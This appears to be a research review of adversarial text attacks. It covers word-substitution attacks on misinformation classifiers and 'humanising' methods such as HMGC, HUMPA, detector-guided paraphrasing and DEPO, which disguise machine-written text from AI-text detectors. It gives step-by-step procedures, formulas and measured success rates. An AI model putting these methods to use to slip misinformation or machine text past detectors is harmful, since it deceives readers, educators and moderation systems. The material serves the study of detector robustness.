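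Some evidence suggests that such ratings can be unreliable. Meng and Wattenhofer asked workers to rate similarity from 1 to 5 and included pairs of identical texts as a check. Identical news items averaged 4.96, but identical film reviews averaged only 4.13, presumably because the workers couldn't easily check that two long reviews were the same. The altered texts had similar averages, 3.29 for news and 3.40 for films, but the news average was 1.67 points below that for identical texts, while the film average was only 0.73 below.

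People can misunderstand even a question about meaning. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues found that many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they had judged whether both words would fit. The researchers added a note explaining the difference between fitting a sentence and preserving its meaning, included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers.

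In three of the studies, people rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning, and the results can be roughly compared by converting each scale to 0–100. TextFooler scored 57 when Morris and colleagues showed people whole passages, 49 when Dyrmishi and colleagues showed them short reviews, and 41 when Hauser and colleagues showed them only the words around a single change. Ratings were lower where people saw less unchanged text around the replacement, but the texts and answer options also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of context.

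### High automatic scores, low human ones

A 2024 competition made it possible to compare automatic and human judgments of the same attacks. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how six teams altered texts to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. The automatic score for each text was a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

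Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network that scores how close two texts are in meaning, and character similarity comes from edit distance. A text that fools the classifier with similarities of 0.82 and 0.97 scores about 0.80 (1 × 0.82 × 0.97).

The organisers planned to draw 100 successful attacks from each team for the human evaluation. They chose the fact-checking task, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, because small edits can easily change what a claim asserts. One participant and one organiser compared each altered text with its original and decided whether it preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements.

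In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) report combining several word-replacement attacks. Their semantic scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 across the tasks, but the judges found that only 11% of their texts preserved the meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of over 99%, but the judges decided that an even smaller share of the texts, 7%, preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The average semantic score for this attack was 0.84 on the same task and against the main classifier in the human evaluation.

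An average similarity of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of the texts would be acceptable, but anyone choosing an attack by its automatic score would have expected far better texts than these.

Lewoniewski and colleagues examined some of their own altered texts for errors. About half of the changes introduced false information, such as turning a "professional athlete" into a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. In fact-checking, reversing a claim can also reverse the correct verdict, since evidence that refuted the old claim may support the new one. The classifier's new answer may then be correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

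They offer two explanations for the high automatic scores. BLEURT may be less sensitive than people to such changes, and it splits long texts into sentences and averages their scores, so the untouched sentences can outweigh a ruined one. They also point out that their examples averaged six sentences, so most of the content usually survived. This defence is weak for fact-checking, where one changed claim can decide the verdict.

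BeamAttack's problems began with its choice of words. It takes replacements from a masked language model, can also delete words, and keeps the candidates that most reduce the classifier's confidence. It compares meanings only at the end, to choose among versions that have already fooled the classifier. In one text, it replaced "together" with "pants", producing "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". It also put in the word "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times. Fazla and colleagues suggest that these words pushed the classifier towards one label or the other, whether or not they made sense in the text.

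Other teams kept the meaning much more often. CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains 680 labelled pairs from all the teams, and the judges found the meaning preserved in 318 (47%). The first two judges agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

One team replaced letters with characters that look like them, such as "1" for "l". The team came last in the automatic ranking but, according to Przybyła and colleagues, ranked high with human judges. The automatic scores were therefore too high for fluent sentences whose meaning had changed and too low for odd spellings that people could still read.

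Some recent work uses large language models as judges. *LBA* (2026), which introduces an attack that uses only the classifier's output label, used both GPT-4o and human evaluators. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film-review sentences correctly. Across five attacks, between 61% and 66% of the altered sentences passed GPT-4o's check for a preserved label, and between 28% and 38% passed its check for fluency. The first check concerns the label, so it has the same weakness as the human labelling tests.

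*perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for rewriting texts without changing their meaning, had Llama-3.3-70B directly compare the meanings of 313 pairs of texts. It also measured edit distance, because two texts that barely differ could easily score high for similar meaning. The model gave low scores to rewritings with altered spelling, although the tool's makers expect readers to recover the meaning. If they are right, the model is biased against misspellings, as BLEURT is. A newer model might rate such texts more as people do.

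### How many attacks survive stricter limits?

If people reject most altered texts, an attack could be restricted to changes they accept. Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler whose limits they set from human ratings. They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the two word vectors. They then generated texts at five thresholds of sentence similarity and asked people whether the meaning was preserved. At 0.98, the average answer was "agree". This threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder, so it isn't directly comparable with a USE score. They also added a grammar checker.

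| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted (1–5) | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two other datasets, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, the attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers told real film-review sentences from altered ones 69% of the time with TextFooler and 59% with TFAdjusted, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

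The limit on word vectors caused most of the fall. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the other two, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the sentence-similarity limit instead brought it to between 23% and 45%, and removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

A better search did not make up for the stricter limits. Under these limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences and TextFooler's on 10.6%, but GeneticAttack's needed about 160 times as many queries. GeneticAttack's search also did slightly better under TextFooler's original limits, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser limits rather than a better search.

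The same caution applies to newer results. The 2026 attack by Singh and colleagues reduces accuracy much further than BAE, but it changes nearly twice as many words and has slightly lower automatic similarity. They recommend it for testing high-stakes systems offline, where a high success rate can be useful even if people would reject many of the texts.

Hauser and colleagues think the limits in TFAdjusted are too strict, because people also accepted some replacements with lower similarity. They tried intermediate settings and also changed how TextFooler measures similarity. Like BAE, TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. When they kept its thresholds but compared every version with the original, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. With a minimum word similarity of 0.7 and a minimum USE similarity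 of 0.90, it fell to 12% on news items and 25% on Yelp reviews.

The share of texts open to a meaning-preserving attack therefore depends on the threshold for preserved meaning, and no threshold matches human judgment exactly. TFAdjusted's average of about 4 leaves room for some texts that readers would reject, and its limits exclude others that they would accept. But some of the remaining successes are clearly classifier errors. In one, a reviewer advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack CD, and changing "film" to "films" was enough to reverse BERT's classification.

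## How do humanising attacks disguise machine-written text?

Humanising attacks make machine-written text less predictable and remove patterns that detectors use to identify it. Some swap individual words, much as BAE does. Others rewrite the whole text or change how a language model chooses its words. These attacks defeat many automatic detectors, but most leave traces of the model's writing style, and readers who often write with language models can usually still recognise the text as machine-written.

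### What detectors measure

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking a likely one, so its output tends to look likely to other language models too. The standard measure is perplexity. If p(wᵢ) is the probability that a model gives to the i-th word of a text after reading the words before it, then for a text of n words

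perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ))

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. People choose unlikely words more often than language models do, so their texts tend to have higher perplexity.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two detectors that appear in many of the studies below, refine this idea, and neither needs labelled examples. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to another model. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of the actual words with that of alternatives a model generates for the same positions.

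Other detectors are classifiers, often built on RoBERTa, trained on texts labelled as human or machine. They can use any pattern that separates the two labels, but may do badly on texts unlike their training data.

Low perplexity is not always a reliable sign of machine writing. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from US federal agencies. Even before any humanising, the detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than chance at telling the rewrites from the originals, with AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39. The models were rewriting human text in a deliberately ornate style, so the result may not hold for text that a model writes from scratch.

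### HMGC, step by step

HMGC applies BAE's basic method to AI-text detectors. Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*, designed it to bring a detector's estimate that a machine wrote the text below the threshold. It works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, which is a local classifier that imitates the target detector. It learns from the target's verdicts on a large collection of texts. In a white-box attack this step is unnecessary, because the attacker can use the detector itself.
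2. Rank the words by importance, using the surrogate's gradients and the text's perplexity.
3. Mask the most important word and collect a masked language model's suggestions for the gap. Try them in the text, and keep a replacement only if it lowers the surrogate's estimate. Then do the same for the next word in the ranking.
4. Check each change against three limits. The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one, the attack may change at most 40% of the words, and the USE similarity must be at least 0.75.
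5. Run the surrogate on the new text. If it still labels the text as machine-written, rank the words again and repeat.

The importance of a word w in step 2 is a weighted sum:

I(w) = 0.8 · G(w) + 0.2 · P(w)

G(w) is the size of the gradient for that word, which measures how strongly a small change in the word's vector would affect the classifier's error. P(w) is the perplexity of the text without the word minus the perplexity of the full text. A high P(w) means that the text is less predictable without the word.

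Suppose, with invented numbers, that "crucial" has a gradient score of 0.5 and deleting it raises the perplexity by 2, while "river" has a gradient score of 0.7 and deleting it leaves the perplexity unchanged. Their combined scores are then 0.8 for "crucial" and 0.56 for "river", so HMGC attacks "crucial" first, although the gradient alone would have put "river" first.

| Step | BAE (replacing words) | HMGC |
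|---|---|---|
| Model that guides the search | The victim classifier | A surrogate, or the victim itself in a white-box attack |
| Ranking of words | Drop in the correct label's probability when the word is deleted | Gradient and change in perplexity |
| When it ranks them | Once, at the start | Again in every round |
| Source of new words | Masked language model | Masked language model |
| Part of speech | Must match | Must match |
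| Minimum USE similarity | 0.8, over a window of 15 words | 0.75, over a window of 50 words |
| Antonyms | Discarded for sentiment classifiers | No separate filter |
| Limit on words changed | None | 40% |

BAE queries the victim throughout its search, whereas HMGC needs the victim's outputs mainly to train its surrogate and can then attack any number of texts locally. HMGC also ranks the words again in every round, so it doesn't rely on an outdated ranking as BAE does.

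HMGC's safeguards for meaning are looser than BAE's. Its similarity threshold is lower, and it compares a longer window of text, so a single swap affects the score less. Zhou and colleagues want the limits to prevent changes such as "I like that guy" becoming "I hate that guy". But a part-of-speech check would allow that swap because both words are verbs, and the similarity score may stay above the threshold even though the meaning is reversed.

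### How often HMGC succeeds

The white-box test used a detector trained on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions. The attack lowered the detector's AUC from 0.9963 to 0.5106, about the level of guessing, and the detector then caught only 2.7% of the machine-written answers.

In the black-box test, Zhou and colleagues attacked CheckGPT, a detector for news, essays and research writing, using a surrogate model trained on its classifications of 720,000 texts. HMGC got 46% of the machine-written texts past the detector, compared with 24% for the best simple baseline, a plainer form of masked-word replacement. DIPPER, a model built to paraphrase whole texts, got 22% past, and asking Llama 2 to rewrite the texts got 7% past.

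The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the surrogate, but much less often against the real detector. Becker and colleagues' attacks on moderation services weakened in a similar way when they could use only a local imitation. The two HMGC tests also used different detectors and texts, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of white-box access. CheckGPT was the easier target for simple attacks. The plain masked-word baseline got 24% of texts past CheckGPT but fewer than 4% past the HC3 detector.

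Zhou and colleagues report that text quality fell on two measures, with a standard readability score dropping by about 8% and perplexity rising by 6.2. They report no human check of whether the meaning survived. HMGC takes its words from the same kind of model as BAE, whose replacements human judges rated very low for meaning, so HMGC's texts probably lose a good deal of meaning too. Perplexity can't settle the question, because it rises both for an unusual but apt word and for a word that makes no sense. HMGC benefits from both kinds of word, since its black-box success fell to 38% without the perplexity term in the ranking.

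### From swapping words to rewriting texts

A substitution attack can produce odd word choices because each new word has to fit into a sentence that otherwise stays the same. A paraphraser can avoid this while changing much more of the text, because it can reorder, merge and split sentences. But the paraphraser is usually a language model too, and its output can contain patterns that show the text is machine-written.

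Plain paraphrasing has mixed results. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that light paraphrasing by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, while heavier rewriting moved their scores towards the uncertain middle of the scale, but not clearly into the human range. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a small model rewrote texts three times with instructions to sound more human. A RoBERTa detector still detected 95% of them, although the rewrites kept only 13% of the events in the originals.

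Paraphrasing reduced detection more in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer. The detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught all 30 GPT-4o articles in one test, but only 57% and 60% in another test where GPT-4o's articles had been paraphrased once.

Detector-guided paraphrasing is more dependable for the attacker. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes several options for each word or piece of a word in the paraphrase. A detector scores the options, and the attack keeps the one that scores as most human, so the detector influences the whole text.

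Cheng and colleagues measured the share of machine texts that each detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of human texts. Plain paraphrasing raised this share by 15% for Fast-DetectGPT and by 9% for RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing. Paraphrasing guided by a RoBERTa detector lowered it by 99% for Fast-DetectGPT and by 64% for RADAR. It lowered the share by an average of 88% across eight detectors, even though the attack used only one of them.

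Cheng and colleagues think the attack transfers because good detectors must all learn roughly the same patterns of human writing to avoid false alarms, so a text that passes as human with one detector also passes with the others. They measured the paraphrases' quality by perplexity and GPT-4o ratings, and found mostly slight losses.

Commercial humanisers have had mixed results in tests. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one such tool lowered the average score from Pangram, a leading commercial detector, to 0.03–0.04. But in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram labelled 93% of humanised machine-written peer reviews as either AI or mixed, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT classified all of them as human. The kind of text and the humaniser can both affect the result, so a success rate from one test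 is a poor guide to results in another.

Humanising can even make AI text easier for a perplexity-based detector to identify. Wang, Zhu and Chen ran an open humaniser on AI rewrites of 92 federal passages, including the 38 described above. The AUC of Binoculars rose from 0.54 to 0.65 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.57 to 0.69. A general-purpose decision model, asked only who had produced each text, did much better than either, with an AUC of 0.94 before humanising and 0.86 after it. However, at a threshold of 0.5, it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI.

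### Steering a large model with a small one

An attacker can also change the language model that writes the text. One method has the model write two answers to each of many prompts, then uses a detector to mark the more human-looking answer in each pair. Fine-tuning (further training) then makes the model more likely to write answers like the marked ones. Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computation, so in *Humanizing the Machine*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model and used it to steer a large one. They call this the humanised proxy attack, or HUMPA.

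At each step, HUMPA compares the small model's probabilities before and after tuning and applies the same shift to the large model:

p′(w) ∝ p_large(w) · (p_tuned(w) / p_small(w))^α

Here p_small and p_tuned are the probabilities that the small model gives to the word w before and after tuning, and α sets the strength of the shift. Suppose the large model gives "crucial" a probability of 0.30 and "key" 0.10, and tuning has halved the small model's probability for "crucial" and doubled it for "key". With α = 1, the products are 0.15 and 0.20, so "key" becomes more likely than "crucial". Setting α to 0 leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged.

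Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that if the small model's tuning reaches its theoretical optimum, steering is equivalent to tuning the large model directly. Preparing the attack on Llama-3-70B took about 14 hours with steering, compared with 51 for direct tuning, although the steered model then took longer to write each text. The attacker needs the large model's word probabilities, which rules out services that return only finished text.

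The average AUC drop of 70.4% reported in the abstract is for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, on one large model, Mixtral-8x7B. Averaged over three datasets, its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.26. On Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-70B, its AUC fell by 26% and 22%, to 0.74 and 0.77. The small model was tuned using Fast-DetectGPT's scores, so HUMPA was built most directly to fool that detector. Binoculars was not used in the tuning, but its AUC on Mixtral fell almost as far, from 0.94 to 0.31.

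An AUC this far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the machine text as more human than the human-written text. Someone who knew of the attack could reverse the detector's verdicts, so the attack with the lowest AUC does not necessarily disguise text best.

HUMPA also has no original text whose meaning it must preserve, because it changes the wording as the model writes. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead limited how far the output's BERTScore and word overlap with reference texts could fall. These limits concern the output's general quality, so a steered answer could still make different claims from the unsteered one.

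Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, also tuned language models to write more like humans and found that relatively few examples substantially reduced detection. They conclude that detectors depend on "linguistic shortcuts", surface features that tuning can change.

### The style that remains

An attack can change the features that a detector measures without changing the style of the writing. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with a detector called StyleDetect. StyleDetect uses a neural network that turns a text into a vector, as a sentence encoder does, but is trained to put texts by the same author close together whatever their topic. It compares a new text with examples of a language model's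 writing and flags it if the styles are similar.

The researchers gave StyleDetect 100 examples of each model's ordinary output and then attacked the texts in several ways. The table shows AUCs on Reddit comments. The first two rows come from one test and the others from a second test with a different set of models.

| Attack | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
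| Model tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler, which imitates an author's style | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Tuning a model against StyleDetect itself lowered the detector's AUC only to 0.96. TinyStyler hid the style best, but it made the text much easier for the other two detectors to catch.

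StyleDetect had the advantage of being given examples from the models under attack. To check how much this mattered, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the same examples to a detector that compared meanings instead of styles. Its AUC averaged 0.73 across the attacks, against 0.95 for StyleDetect, so the examples alone do not explain the result. They did not test HMGC or HUMPA. The tuned model in the table was trained using Fast-DetectGPT's scores, much as HUMPA's small model is, which suggests that HUMPA would leave a fingerprint too. HMGC is harder to predict, since a different model from the one that wrote the text makes its changes.

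The researchers attribute this to the lack of a general human style for an attack to imitate. Each person has particular habits, and a text that avoids machine-like features may not resemble any particular person's writing. They therefore built a paraphraser that imitates one author at a time. They trained it on pairs of human comments and machine paraphrases to turn each paraphrase back into the author's wording. They then tuned it against a detector trained to recognise the paraphraser's output.

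One example starts with a comment by the language model Mistral-7B: "I know, right? The suspense was killing me!" The paraphraser's version begins "Lol yea it was killing me I was so pumped". Paraphrasing raised the full comment's perplexity from 19 to 139. A model tuned only against a detector produced a stiff, formal comment on the same subject, with a perplexity of 67.

None of the nine detectors in the study could reliably tell the paraphraser's output from human writing when given one short text. The detectors could average their scores over several texts from the same source, which made small differences easier to detect. The paraphraser remained hard to detect on Reddit with up to 50 texts, but five were enough to detect it on blogs, which are more formal than the comments it had learned from. Five texts were also enough to detect the model tuned only against a detector on Reddit.

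### Can readers still recognise humanised text?

Most people can't reliably recognise machine-written text even when nobody has humanised it. In a study by Russell and colleagues, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, along with about half of the human-written ones. Professional knowledge of the subject may not help much. The 2026 review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes studies in which spine surgeons could not identify machine-written application statements and university lecturers recognised only 57% of machine-written academic texts.

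Experience of writing with language models seems to make people much better at spotting machine-written text. Russell and colleagues found one reader who used the models daily for editing and was almost always right, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The five readers received no training or feedback. In each of five tests, they read 60 articles, half of them machine-written, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles in total.

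For the last test, the researchers had o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, write humanised articles. They gave it the readers' list of the clues they relied on, such as overused words, tidy conclusions and quotations that all sound alike, and told it to avoid them. The readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. Fast-DetectGPT caught 23% of the humanised ones and Binoculars 7%, while the better of two versions of Pangram caught 97%.

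A single experienced reader is a much less reliable judge than a panel of five voting together. Individually, the readers caught an average of 74% of the humanised articles. Four caught between 87% and 100%, but the fifth caught none, apparently because that reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another reader flagged seven of the 30 human-written articles as AI. The readers were also less confident than in the earlier tests. Some clues survived the humanising, such as the habit of adding titles like "Dr." and "Prof." to people's names.

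A larger study, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), found that better prompts do make machine text harder to recognise. Nineteen language-technology researchers tried to tell human from machine text in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. They then helped write new prompts calling for more specific details and less uniform structure, and their accuracy on the resulting texts fell to 72.5%. In most of the tests they had to pick the human text from a pair of one human and one machine text, so guessing would have given 50%. Judging a single text, as a teacher or editor usually must, is probably harder.

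Disguising a text can also introduce problems that readers notice. *Frankentext* (2025) describes stories that a language model assembled largely from passages by human authors. The detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught none of them, and Pangram caught 33%, but human readers thought 56% were likely to be AI-written, often because of abrupt changes of tone.

None of these studies tested the output of HMGC, HUMPA or the paraphraser that imitates a particular author on experienced readers. The closest evidence comes from models trained on a particular kind of human writing. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), ordinary readers judged tweets correctly 61% of the time when the machine-written ones came from an untuned model, but 54% of the time when they came from a model fine-tuned to write more like real users. The cues that had helped readers with the untuned model misled them with the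 fine-tuned one.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar change among readers with graduate training in creative writing. They strongly preferred excerpts by human writers to those from a model given only instructions and a few examples, but they preferred the model's excerpts when it had been fine-tuned on all the works of the author it was imitating. The readers judged which text was better and closer to the author's style, not which one a machine had written.

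## How much meaning does evasion cost?

Attacks can usually fool a classifier more often when they are allowed to stray further from the original text. How far they have to stray depends on the search method and the classifier. Published figures on how well attacks preserve meaning can mislead, because the usual similarity scores are too low for good paraphrases and can stay high when the meaning is reversed.

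### Two ways to write the trade-off

Let E(y) be the probability, according to an AI-text detector, that a person wrote the rewritten text y. Let S(x, y) be the similarity between y and the original x. One way to write the trade-off is a weighted sum:

maximise E(y) + w · S(x, y)

The weight w sets how much evasion the attacker would give up for a gain in similarity. With w = 0.5, the attacker would accept a loss of up to 0.05 in evasion for a gain of 0.10 in similarity. But the formula doesn't set how similar the final text must be, so the attacker has to pick a weight, run the attack and check the similarity of the result.

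In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrasing model with such a sum as the reward. The model writes several paraphrases of each text, and training makes it more likely to write ones like those with the highest totals. In early trials, raising the weight on similarity from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the average evasion score from 0.77 to 0.67 without raising similarity. Training for similarity alone gave the lowest similarity of the four settings. All four similarities were between 0.964 and 0.978, so their order may be chance, but the weight clearly gave little control over similarity.

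The other way is to set a floor τ for similarity and maximise evasion above it:

maximise the average of E(y), provided that the average of S(x, y) is at least τ

Wang, Shen and colleagues built an attack called DEPO on this formulation in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), using BERTScore as S and a floor of 0.85. The floor applies to the average over many texts, so some rewrites can fall well below it if others score high enough to offset them.

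DEPO enforces the floor with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a weight on similarity that changes during training. When the average similarity is below the floor, λ rises and similarity counts for more. When the average is above the floor, λ falls, though never below zero, and the model can concentrate on evasion. The rule is:

new λ = max(0, λ − 0.1 · (average similarity − 0.85))

Training starts with λ = 0. Suppose the first rewrites have an average BERTScore of 0.80, which is 0.05 too low. Then λ becomes 0 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.005. After 100 steps with the same shortfall, λ would be 0.5.

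That would be enough to change which rewrites the training favours. DEPO scores each rewrite by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for rewrites of the same text. Suppose rewrite A is 1.0 above average on evasion and 1.2 below on similarity, while B is 0.2 above on evasion and 0.8 above on similarity. A scores higher when λ = 0, by 1.0 to 0.2, but B scores higher when λ = 0.5, by 0.6 to 0.4.

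Since λ is a weight, a well-chosen fixed weight could in theory lead to the same compromise. The multiplier's advantage is that the attacker specifies the desired similarity and the training procedure searches for the weight.

### What a similarity floor costs

Wang, Shen and colleagues compared these approaches on 1,600 machine-written texts from MAGE, a collection of human and machine texts that comes with its own detector. They had trained the attacks against that detector. An attack succeeded if the detector gave the text less than a 50% chance of being machine-written.

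| Method | BERTScore | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for similarity only | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| DEPO, with a floor of 0.85 | 0.857 | 72.5% |
| Plain paraphrase, no detector | 0.854 | 3.0% |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on similarity | 0.837 | 34.7% |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 on similarity | 0.834 | 76.8% |
| Weighted sum, 0.1 on similarity | 0.805 | 91.3% |
| Trained for evasion only | 0.798 | 89.5% |

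DEPO and the plain paraphrase have almost the same BERTScore, yet DEPO succeeded 24 times as often. By this measure, most of its evasion therefore involved no extra loss of meaning. Removing the floor raised the success rate by another 17 percentage points and lowered BERTScore by 0.059.

The optimisation method also matters. DEPO beat the weighted sum that had a similarity weight of 0.5 in both columns, so that attack lost some similarity without evading the classifier more often. The weights also made the trade-off hard to control. Raising the similarity weight from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the success rate by more than half but raised BERTScore by only 0.003, and none of the three weighted attacks reached 0.85. A finer search, with weights between 0.5 and 1, might have found a better compromise. The order of the last two rows is uncertain, because another table in the same paper reports a higher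 success rate for the attack trained for evasion only.

The tradeoff also depends on the detector's threshold. When set to falsely flag 1% of human texts, the MAGE detector missed 95.7% of DEPO's texts and 99.5% of those from the attack trained only for evasion. Keeping to the floor therefore lowered the evasion rate by about four points instead of 17. The detector also missed 27.6% of plain paraphrases, so a threshold that protects human writers makes evasion easier with any of these methods.

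In a smaller test with floors of 0.80 and 0.85, the detector gave DEPO's texts an average probability of human authorship of 0.867 and 0.707, respectively. With a floor of 0.90, the average fell to 0.019, and the attack had practically stopped working.

Evasion may be possible without a large loss of meaning. Plain paraphrases, which weren't tuned to evade anything, averaged a BERTScore of 0.854, so a floor of 0.90 rules out much ordinary rewording. The model trained for similarity alone reached 0.993 by hardly rewording at all. In a news passage about an Olympic rower, it changed only one verb, from "hit" to "amassed". BERTScores between 0.85 and 1 may therefore mostly reflect how much of the wording has changed. Wang, Shen and colleagues chose 0.85 partly because plain paraphrases pass it.

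### Detectors the attack never trained on

The same DEPO texts also evaded detectors that were not used in training, but the gains were smaller. The table shows how often each detector misclassified machine text as human.

| Texts | MAGE | RoBERTa | RADAR | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 32% | 28% | 47% | 53% |
| Plain paraphrase | 3% | 47% | 26% | 74% | 74% |
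| DEPO | 73% | 58% | 36% | 92% | 91% |

Binoculars already missed 47% of the unaltered texts and 74% of the plain paraphrases, so the 92% against it is less impressive than it looks. Against RADAR, DEPO gained only eight points over no attack. Some of these rates may also depend on the set-up. On a subset of 640 texts, DEPO's success rate was 84% against RoBERTa and 57% against RADAR, although the detectors' AUCs were nearly the same as in the main test. This suggests that the thresholds differed, but the paper describes them as unchanged.

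Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a second version of DEPO against RADAR, using texts from another collection, RAID. It fooled RADAR 95.2% of the time with a BERTScore of 0.850, while a version trained only for evasion succeeded 98.3% of the time with a BERTScore of 0.775. The floor lowered the success rate by about three percentage points, compared with 17 against the MAGE detector. But RADAR was an easier target and missed 44% of these texts before any attack.

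How well each version evaded a detector depended largely on which detector it was trained against. On RAID texts, the version trained against MAGE's detector fooled that detector 86% of the time, compared with 19% for the version trained against RADAR. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a platform uses may therefore lose just as much similarity but evade detection much less often.

Rewrites of new kinds of text don't always meet the minimum BERTScore either. The MAGE-trained version averaged 0.825 on academic peer reviews. Plain paraphrases of the same reviews averaged 0.818, so the reviews may be harder to reword without lowering the score.

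### When the search ignores similarity

Some attacks, such as the genetic algorithm of Singh and colleagues, measure similarity only after the search. Like GeneticAttack, this algorithm evolves a population of altered texts, and it favours those that bring the classifier closest to a wrong label. It takes new words from word vectors, which helps preserve the meaning, but it does not penalise texts that have lost it.

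These are the results on film-review sentences for WordCNN, a small neural network that classifies texts from their word vectors. The A2T attack chooses words by their gradients and replaces them with synonyms.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | USE similarity | Queries per text | Total run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | – | – | – | – |
| A2T | 44.3% | 13.7% | 0.86 | 16 | 117 s |
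| BAE | 27.6% | 12.9% | 0.85 | 59 | 666 s |
| Genetic algorithm | 5.8% | 21.4% | 0.83 | 92 | 66 s |

The genetic algorithm lowered accuracy by 22 points more than BAE did, with similarity 0.02 lower. It used more queries but took a tenth of the time, probably because BAE has to run BERT and a sentence encoder as well as the victim model. The number of queries therefore matters most when attacking a platform that limits or monitors them, and computing time in offline tests.

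The trade-off was much worse on news items with a BERT classifier. The genetic algorithm lowered accuracy to 73.2%, about eight points below BAE's 81.6%, but its similarity score was 0.88, compared with 0.93 for BAE. BERT was harder to fool, and the genetic algorithm's extra word changes achieved less.

You can't tell much about individual texts from averages this close together. In one review, the genetic algorithm turned "powerful, naturally dramatic" into "emphatic, naturally whopping", which is odd but still praise. BAE changed fewer words in that review, but it changed "powerful" to "short". Singh and colleagues think, based on a handful of examples, that their replacements often stay closer to the literal meaning than BAE's. But people have rejected most word-replacement attacks that changed fewer words than theirs. Even so, the review above shows why the share of words changed is a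 poor measure of lost meaning.

### What HMGC's limits contribute

Another way to estimate the trade-off between evasion and meaning is to remove an attack's safeguards one at a time. Zhou and colleagues did this with HMGC, their attack that swaps words to make machine-generated text seem human-written. The table shows the results of the black-box test against the detector CheckGPT.

| Version of HMGC | Attack success rate | Rise in perplexity |
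|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46.4% | 6.17 |
| Without the similarity limit | 47.6% | 6.36 |
| Without the cap on words changed | 46.3% | 6.17 |
| Without the part-of-speech check | 43.7% | 5.86 |
| Without perplexity in the ranking | 38.3% | 5.66 |

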